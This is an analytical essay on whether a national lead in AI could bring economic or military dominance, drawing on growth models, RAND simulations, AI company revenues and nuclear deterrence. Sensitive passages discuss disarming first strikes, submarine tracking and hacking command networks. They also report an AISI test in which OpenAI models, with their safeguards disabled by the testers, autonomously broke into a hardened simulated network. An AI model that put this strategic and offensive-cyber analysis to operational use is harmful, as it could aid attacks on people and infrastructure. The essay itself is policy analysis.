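Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If a leader starts at 60, a follower starts at 40, and *k* is 0.0005, the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and the follower at 2 percent.

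| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | about 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The first 20 years look like ordinary competition, but by year 30 the leader is growing at 30 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent. The follower never gets poorer, and its output almost triples, but its share of total output falls from 40 percent to 2 percent.

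The formula gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can only describe the period before the economy runs into physical limits. For one country to end up with nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks AI and machines could eventually double in a matter of weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

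### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The example treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while other countries kept trading with one another, the same formula and the same *k* would take the United States from 25 to 36 in 25 years, and the rest of the world from 75 to 1,200. Isolation helps only a country or bloc that already produces more than half of world output.

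Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The American share itself is already about a quarter, so it could not rise eightfold.) China might also pass half if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

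But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more chips. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell to a third, a leader with 60 percent of the total would still have 60 percent, and it would soon recover at the growth rates he has in mind. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead.

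This assumes that the losses would be equal. Suppose the leader's output fell to a third of its earlier level, while the output of its rivals, who had kept the chipmaking machines, fell only by half. If the leader had started at 60 and its rivals at 40, both would then be at 20.

### Why American AI might build German robots

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century.

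He expects AI to spread even if the United States has a big lead, because most of the factories and workers it needs are abroad. If an American model can design a better robot, for example, its owner can make a lot of money by selling the model's help to manufacturers in countries such as Germany. German workers then build the robots in Germany, and those robots build the next generation there too.

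For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many of these sales. That would make Americans poorer in the short run and could hand the customers to Chinese AI companies. It would also shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson sees two ways the United States might outgrow the world anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or, in what he considers the most likely route, the United States and its allies could extend today's controls on chip exports into a wider effort to leave authoritarian countries behind.

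If the allies took that route together, middle powers such as Germany and Japan would belong to the bloc that outgrew everyone else. They could share in the growth without a frontier model of their own, but some members of the bloc might later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

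Davidson thinks that a common ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could stop part of itself from breaking away. An ally of the United States is a separate country, so it would have to rely on the common ideology, but the export order of June 2026 made no exception for democracies.

He tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only under demanding conditions. The leader or its bloc would have to produce more than half of world output, be willing to accept a temporary loss, and work hard to stop its technology from spreading.

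### Whether copying could keep pace

Technology may spread too slowly to help the countries that are behind during an intelligence explosion. Suppose German engineers need six months to take apart and copy a new American machine. If American research is running at 100 times the normal speed, the United States makes 50 years of normal progress in those six months, and the German copy is obsolete by the time it is finished. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know the secrets once AI was doing the research.

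Countries trying to catch up with the leader would use AI too. Because copiers start with a working example, AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, provided the copiers' AI is about as good as the inventors'. It would be if the leading company sold its best model to everyone. But if the company used the model to develop its own robots, it would have good reason to stop customers from using the model to copy them. Followers might then have only older or weaker AI, and a six-month lag could be an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion.

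A large gap in AI also weakens the requirement that a leader start with half of world output, because that requirement assumes *k* is the same for everyone. If the leader's AI lets it turn output into growth more effectively, its *k* is higher. Under the formula, a country with 5 percent of world output would outgrow the other 95 percent if its *k* were more than 19 times theirs.

The result then depends on how much the leader can build before others get similar AI. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's factories and machines, and only it can expand for the next six months. It would finish with 32 percent of the world total if its stock doubled every year, or 57 percent if its stock doubled every three months, in which case it could cut everyone else off. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period soon after AI matched human abilities, but he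 now thinks it could be faster if a burst of AI self-improvement came first.

Existing companies could slow the leader down further. ASML, for example, might demand a large share of the profits before it helped improve its machines, because it could wait six months and work with a follower instead.

If a country pulled ahead, it could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose better technology gives the United States 90 percent of world output. Other countries would eventually catch up, once US technology reached the limits of what is possible. But if the United States had claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy by then, the others would have only a tenth of it to use. Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a larger share of space resources than its share of world output. Other countries would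 have strong reasons to resist if they saw what was happening.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma studies a different kind of feedback in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The title refers to a lead that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance with its own policies. In his model, this can happen between two economies of the same size.

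The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, Δ*x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, Δ*z*, is the difference in how much of the economy's work AI does. The hardware gap, Δ*h*, is the difference in chips, data centres and energy. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The technology and deployment gaps, together with ordinary capital, determine Δ*y*, the gap in income per person.

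Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates per year:

- Δ*x* changes by *λx*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*
- Δ*z* changes by *λz*Δ*z* + *ρ*Δ*x*
- Δ*h* changes by *λh*Δ*h* + *μ*Δ*y*

Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative *λ* means the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, it halves about every five years. A positive *λx* means the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The other letters link the gaps to one another: *β* is how much a country learns from using AI widely, *ρ* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *μ* is how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

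A lead can grow even if AI doesn't improve itself. Sytsma calls one way this can happen a development flywheel: wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. When *λx* and *λz* are both negative, the flywheel makes the gaps grow if

*βρ* > *λxλz*

Suppose *λx* and *λz* are both −0.2 and the two gaps are both 1. Each gap loses 0.2 a year to copying and catch-up. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, each gap gains 0.1 a year from the other, so both shrink. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, each gains 0.3 and both grow. The formula gives the same results, because *βρ* is less than *λxλz* in the first case (0.01 against 0.04) and greater in the second (0.09 against 0.04).

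A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because a country can't deploy more AI than its chips can run. The leader can still pull away if it spends enough of its extra income on hardware. If capital adjusts quickly, this reinvestment makes the lead grow when *βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*). For example, if *λx* is −0.1, *λh* is −0.3, *β* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. A chip shortage that holds both countries back can therefore still favour the richer one. Heise's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has described a similar loop in her company's business. More compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute.

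### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months.

| Result after 20 years | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The economies converge | 21% |
| They diverge, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
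| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that put a tenth of its output into AI hardware would spend as much in a year as the follower's entire economy produced in ten. A longer head start made such a gap more common but hardly changed how many simulations converged.

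Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 percent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. The other 82 reached it without such progress, 80 of them through the reinvestment loop. The median time to that gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, according to a shorter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

The table's 51 percent depends on the range of *λx* values simulated, so it should not be read as the chance of dominance. Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations assumed that AI progress reinforces itself. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who accepts the model but sees only a one-in-five chance of self-reinforcing progress should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about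 20 percent.

The top of the range is also a strong assumption. Because the gaps are logarithms, a *λx* of 0.50 squares the ratio between the two countries' technology every 1.4 years, even without the other feedbacks. A twofold lead would grow to fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold in just over four years. Sytsma bases the figure on an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. If only a tenth did, the top of the range would be about 0.2. He also keeps *λx* constant for all 20 years, although self-improvement might stop much sooner and give the follower time to catch up.

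The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods and services, and companies with the power to set prices. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, though a version in which AI replaces them only imperfectly can still produce runaway leads. It also assumes that AI's owners can always control it. Because the model leaves out trade, it can show one country getting much richer than another, but not doing so at the other's expense. Sytsma points out that a leader that exported AI-intensive products to the follower might leave both better off.

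### Whether a follower could act in time

Sytsma took the simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

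| Policy | AI progress reinforces itself? | Hundredfold gap avoided, medium effort | Hundredfold gap avoided, strong effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 15% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforces itself, even strong restrictions on the leader's access to chips and markets usually only delay the outcome, by a little over a year on average. They slow the leader's economy, but its AI keeps improving itself. The restrictions work much better when the lead depends on reinvestment, because they cut the link between income and hardware, though this result comes from only about 80 simulations.

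Overall, Sytsma finds that weak measures taken early do more for the follower than strong ones taken late. If progress is self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases, provided it begins early enough. He warns that a policy that works at a twofold income gap may fail at a fivefold one. But a twofold gap is a poor warning sign in practice, because output per person in the United States is already more than two and a half times China's, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

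Few countries could carry out full-stack denial. The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips because American companies design most of them. Germany and Canada have no comparable leverage over the United States, and even countries that control a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands, have found it hard to use. For most trailing states, the more practical question is how much they would pay for the leader's AI.

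### Who collects the income

Suppose AI does work worth $1 trillion a year in a country with a $4 trillion economy, and the country buys all of it from abroad. A supplier without competitors might charge 80 percent of what the work is worth, so the country would send $800 billion abroad each year, a fifth of its output. If several suppliers competed, the price would fall towards the cost of running the models. If it fell to 10 percent of the work's value, the country would pay $100 billion, or 2.5 percent of its output. The country relies on foreign AI equally in both cases, but it pays eight times as much when the supplier has no competitors.

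Forethought expects the level of competition among American AI companies to decide who gains from their trade with German manufacturers. A single AI company could take most of the profit, but if several competed, most of it might go to the German companies that provide the factories.

Even a monopolist can't charge more for its AI than the extra value it provides over the next-best option. If the leader's AI could do $1 trillion worth of work and a free open-weight model could do $700 billion of it, customers would pay at most $300 billion for the leader's AI. Followers that stay a few months behind therefore hold down the price of frontier AI, even for people who never use the followers' models. If the lag grew until open-weight models could do only $100 billion of the work, the leader could charge up to $900 billion.

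The holder's government could also offset the effect of competition on prices by taxing AI exports or limiting how much its companies can sell abroad. Foreigners would then pay something closer to a monopoly price, and with a tax the extra money would go to the treasury. Without a tax, the income goes to the companies and their shareholders, some of them foreign, and the government collects only ordinary taxes. The customer country's government can tax the factories on its own soil, whoever owns the AI that runs them.

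High prices could do more harm over time if the supplier invested the money in the customer's economy. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, roughly four times annual world output. At the same ratio, the country in the example would have $16 trillion of capital. A monopolist that spent the whole $800 billion a year buying that capital could own all of it in about 20 years, if the government allowed it. The country's factories would still be running, but foreigners would receive the profits as well as the payments for AI.

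The first company to automate AI research could gain a monopoly. Davidson suggests that it might use a temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, or lobby for rules that kept rivals out. To outgrow the whole world by itself, it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital. If it began with $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson considers this unlikely.

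### What AI companies earn abroad

Current payments for AI are tiny by comparison. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). About a third of it came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news item on the company's filing for its stock market listing (东方财富网 2026, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*). Foreign customers therefore paid about $1.5 billion.

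Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year by the end of October. If a third of that still comes from abroad, other countries are paying Anthropic about $27 billion a year, which is less than 0.04 percent of their combined output of roughly $75 trillion.

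Including OpenAI makes little difference. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts that company's annualised revenue in July at $40 billion. Even if the two companies earned all their revenue abroad, it would equal 0.16 percent of other countries' output, compared with the 2.5 percent that a country with competing suppliers pays in the example above.

The growth rate is a better reason for concern. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. If that pace continued and the foreign share of its revenue stayed the same, other countries would be paying Anthropic alone 2.5 percent of their output in a little under three years. This is only an extrapolation, and growth has already slowed from 144 percent in the previous quarter.

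Foreigners also seem to use more AI than they pay for. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. In *OpenAI's International Conundrum*, Muppidi cites an estimate that nearly 90 percent of ChatGPT users are outside the United States and Canada, which she considers a problem for OpenAI's hopes of building a large advertising business. But someone on a free plan in India benefits from the model without sending any money to California. Consumer use of Claude can be compared only roughly with Anthropic's revenue, however, because less than a fifth of that revenue comes from subscriptions.

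Investors have been covering part of Anthropic's costs. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. But company accounts don't measure what Anthropic's AI is worth to its customers, so they can't show whether its prices are closer to 10 percent of that value or to 80 percent.

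Much of the money goes into American companies' hardware. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion over the next decade to compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD, and it must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. This looks like the reinvestment loop in the RAND model, but so far Anthropic has relied far more on outside funding than on income. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion, while its revenue since 2023 was only about $21 billion. A follower can therefore fall behind before the leader has earned much, because investors expect the leader to win. Some of the spending also goes abroad, especially to Taiwan for chips.

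### Relative decline and absolute loss

A country can fall far behind without getting poorer, like the follower whose output rose from 40 to 118. Leicht expects this to happen to countries that shut themselves off from frontier AI. They would do well by today's standards, but goods such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy a shrinking share of a booming world economy, and these countries would have almost no say in world affairs.

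A follower that falls behind the leader can end up with less of a good in fixed supply, even while its own economy grows. Suppose both spend 5 percent of their income on a rare mineral, and the world produces 100 tonnes of it a year. When the leader's economy is 60 and the follower's is 40, the follower gets 40 tonnes. When they are 6,000 and 118, it gets about 2 tonnes, even though it spends almost three times as much. The same could happen with land, energy or the best researchers. If the follower's factories needed the mineral and there were no substitute, its output could not have grown to 118.

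Countries could also lose income because AI takes over work that their people do now. If the $1 trillion of AI work in the $4 trillion economy is new rather than a replacement for existing jobs, the country produced $3 trillion before AI. After paying its AI suppliers, it keeps $3.2 trillion under a monopoly and $3.9 trillion under competition, so it gains either way.

Now suppose that people used to do the same $1 trillion of work, so the country already produced $4 trillion. If those workers find nothing else to do, the country again keeps $3.2 trillion with one supplier or $3.9 trillion with competing suppliers, but both are now losses. For the country to break even, the displaced workers would have to produce $800 billion elsewhere in the first case, but only $100 billion in the second. Individual companies would still buy the AI at the monopoly price, because it costs them 20 percent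 less than their workers did.

A country that refused to buy foreign AI would still lose income because, as Leicht points out, its exporters would have to compete with foreign goods that AI had made cheaper. If it had no AI companies to tax, it would have to support its displaced workers while its exporters were earning less.

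## Whether an AI lead could defeat armed rivals

In the RAND simulations that ended in a hundredfold income gap, the leader typically took at least ten years to reach that gap. A military lead could matter sooner, because a country can win a war with better weapons while its economy is still an ordinary size. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024.

### Decades of progress in a few years

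Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence as the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then build what they designed, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

He cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence of what such a lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but he puts its technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

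If superintelligence brought a century of progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which would equal about six years at that pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

### How far the Gulf War comparison carries

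The coalition's lead consisted of weapons already in service and crews trained to use them. A superhuman AI would start with designs, which an army would still have to build and learn to use. James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). These delays would not necessarily shrink the lead, since the follower would face them too. But if new weapons took two years to build, a rival that noticed the programme would have two years to prepare.

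Iraq was also an unusually easy opponent. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the lopsided result came from advanced technology meeting badly trained troops, and that technology alone would not have produced it. The coalition also had a limited aim, which was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

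The comparison is weakest against a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

### Why retaliation is the hardest obstacle

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Fearon stresses that such a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its enemy's army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, even by a state with better tanks or drones.

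Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could remove the threat of retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down the missiles. It could also combine all three.

Destroying every target is difficult because the attacker can't fail against any of them. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is that probability raised to the power of the number of targets.

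| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real attempts would not be independent, because one type of decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors might save many weapons at once. The attacker also could not check its estimates, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI to locate all of China's weapons.

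Small arsenals are more exposed. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one on patrol. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find that one and destroy the rest in port.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and destroy every submarine at nearly the same moment. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic. AI could help the attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

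Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large AI lead could make the search for submarines practical. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes satellites whose radar could spot the faint wake a submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers, which can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite would lose track of submarines, so underwater drones would have to follow them. Today's drones have trouble operating alone, and most have little endurance.

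Navies can protect their submarines by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarine noise as decoys, or keeping the submarines close to home, where friendly forces can defend them. Fearon repeats a suggestion that Russia could hide some in Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But if Aschenbrenner is right, AI could do 20 years of ordinary research in much less time.

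China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. The main task in finding them is picking out patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can read, and AI is already good at this. An attacker would not need a truck's exact location, because it could bombard a small area. But a state does not need advanced AI to make its trucks harder to hit. If a truck can drive twice as fast, it could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large when the warhead arrives. The state can also use tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over the roads.

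Technology was helping states find their rivals' nuclear weapons long before the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that states were losing the ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their abstract for a talk on the same work says that accurate weapons had made armoured silos more vulnerable and better sensors had undermined concealment. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas disputed their argument in *New Era or New Error?* (2019).

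AI can also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI could make deception so effective that the technology becomes a "fog of war machine". He expects countries to use AI to design decoys and false signals aimed at an enemy's AI. A RAND report he co-wrote, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and others, 2026), recommends that the American armed forces use AI to improve deception, field large numbers of weapons, support independent local commanders and resist hacking. All four would also help a country facing a more advanced opponent.

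### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could disable the systems that detect an attack and send the launch order, rather than destroy the missiles themselves. The American network has more than 150 of these systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would help little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which might survive a direct nuclear hit.

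Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route to defeating an armed rival, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would need to stay inside the rival's network undetected, because a rival that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Testing the malware on the real network would carry the same risk, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of a system it knew only partly. Fearon expects threatened states to disconnect more of their equipment from outside networks. He also suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which looks prudent now that AI has found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

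Even completely cutting a rival's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead. An attacker that cut communications would probably gain some time to find the weapons, but would still have to destroy them.

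### Stopping the missiles

An attacker with good enough missile defence would not have to destroy all of its rival's weapons. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent. The remaining 1 percent, about three weapons, would be a national disaster if they were nuclear rather than conventional. If a submarine with 200 warheads escaped the attack, two would get through at the same interception rate.

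Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop than most of the weapons in that attack. They travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach their targets in under 30 minutes. The defender has to tell warheads from decoys, and a rival can conceal or falsify the test data needed to train an AI to do this. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a missile defense system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

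A rival could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. Fearon suggests a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. He grants AI might help detect them, but can't see how the attacker could be sure it had found them all.

### What cheap engineering would change

Pimpale thinks the cost of missile defence has protected nuclear deterrence more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a rival can defeat the defence by building more missiles. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The $3.5 trillion system would then cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford.

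Pimpale's own figures show how demanding that forecast is. In the accounts of two rocket companies he uses, research and administration make up about 50 percent of spending at one and 70 percent at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to roughly a half or a third of their current level. To get down to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks some components leave room for such cuts. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

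The rival would respond as well. Suppose interceptors fell to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million. If the rival added 20 decoys to each missile at $10,000 per decoy, and the defender couldn't tell them from the warhead, each missile would cost $1.2 million and require 21 interceptors costing $2.1 million. Attacking would again be cheaper than defending. But a leader with a much larger economy could afford to outspend the rival on every exchange, so the economic growth described in the previous section could eventually produce a military advantage too.

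The main danger is a temporary window in which the leader improves faster than its rival can adapt. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, so the Navy at times tracked them well, though never well enough to destroy them all. A modern rival would probably notice a huge programme of satellites and interceptors and have years to respond, but it might not notice a better AI analysing data the leader already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a very fast jump in AI could change their conclusion for this reason, although commanders would still need time to test the system and decide whether to trust it.

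Fear of such a window could be dangerous even if the window never opened. A RAND study covered by GovExec (2018) warned that a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a country feel less secure. The country might then build more weapons or put them on higher alert, which would raise the risk of an accidental war. It might also sabotage the leader's AI. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from about 350 in 2023. Whatever China's reasons, more warheads make a disarming attack harder.

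### The evidence from hacking

Aschenbrenner also expects superhuman hacking to cripple older armed forces. This part of his argument is the easiest to test today. The UK AI Security Institute reported the most relevant result on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

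The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but had no login details for it. It had to take control of the research division's Windows systems without human help.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
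|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments and built their own tools. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

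The test was easier than an attack on a well-run organisation in several ways. Automated software protected the computers, but there were no security staff, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

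The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, as a state that controlled the models could do.

Performance against real products was less consistent. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in its tests on real software and hardware. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 percent of the Hard ones.

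Armed forces use ordinary computer networks to manage supplies, repairs and staff, so attacks like this could slow an army down. A thousand attempts at the median cost would total only $168,000. The results are much less informative about nuclear command systems, because many of these have no outside connection through which a model could start an attack. The advantage might also be brief, because open-weight models have been only months behind in hacking, and rivals could use them to attack the leader's networks or repair their own.

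Fearon expects that if both sides were good at hacking, neither could be confident that its equipment would work, which might discourage both from starting a war. He is more worried about a period in which only one side could find every intruder in its systems and disable the enemy's communications. Those abilities could be a great advantage in a conventional war, even if nuclear weapons still prevented conquest.

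### Coercion without disarming anyone

A state with military superiority might frighten a rival into giving way even if it could not win a nuclear war. Fearon compares confrontations between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have had little success in forcing North Korea to change policies it considers vital, although their combined economies are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's.

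An AI lead could still make a state willing to run greater risks by reducing the damage it expects to suffer. Suppose a government would accept a 1 percent risk of losing 20 cities to achieve some goal. If AI-assisted attacks and defences cut the likely loss to two cities, and the government simply multiplied probability by damage, it would accept a 10 percent risk for the same goal, which would make its threats more believable. This is roughly the argument for what strategists call damage limitation, which has long been American policy. Many academics reject it because they think losing even a few cities would be unbearable, so no government would take the larger risk.

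The leading state would have trouble using a secret advantage to threaten a rival. It would have to give some evidence that it could find the rival's submarines or enter its command network, and the rival could then move the submarines or repair the network. A secret ability is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for bargaining, while visible advantages such as a large missile defence system are better suited to threats.

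A smaller AI advantage would probably be most useful in disputes that a nuclear-armed rival did not think worth risking nuclear war over. Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI would help target American forces in the Pacific. If both sides had similar AI, he expects defenders would benefit more, because attackers must cross open ground where sensors can find them.

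Lieber and Press (2016) warn that a country losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to force its opponent to stop. The more AI strengthened the leading state's conventional forces, the sooner a nuclear rival might face that choice, so the leading state could endanger itself by pressing its advantage.

Most countries cannot make such a threat because they have no nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Canada rely on the United States to deter nuclear attacks on them, and that protection would be worthless if the United States were the state threatening them. The Gulf War is a better guide to the position of non-nuclear countries than to China's or Russia's. A non-nuclear country with a strong army could still inflict heavy losses on an invader, but if the leading AI state's drones and missiles had already defeated that army, the country would have no way to punish it comparable to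 nuclear retaliation.

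## Whether the holder would turn the advantage on other states

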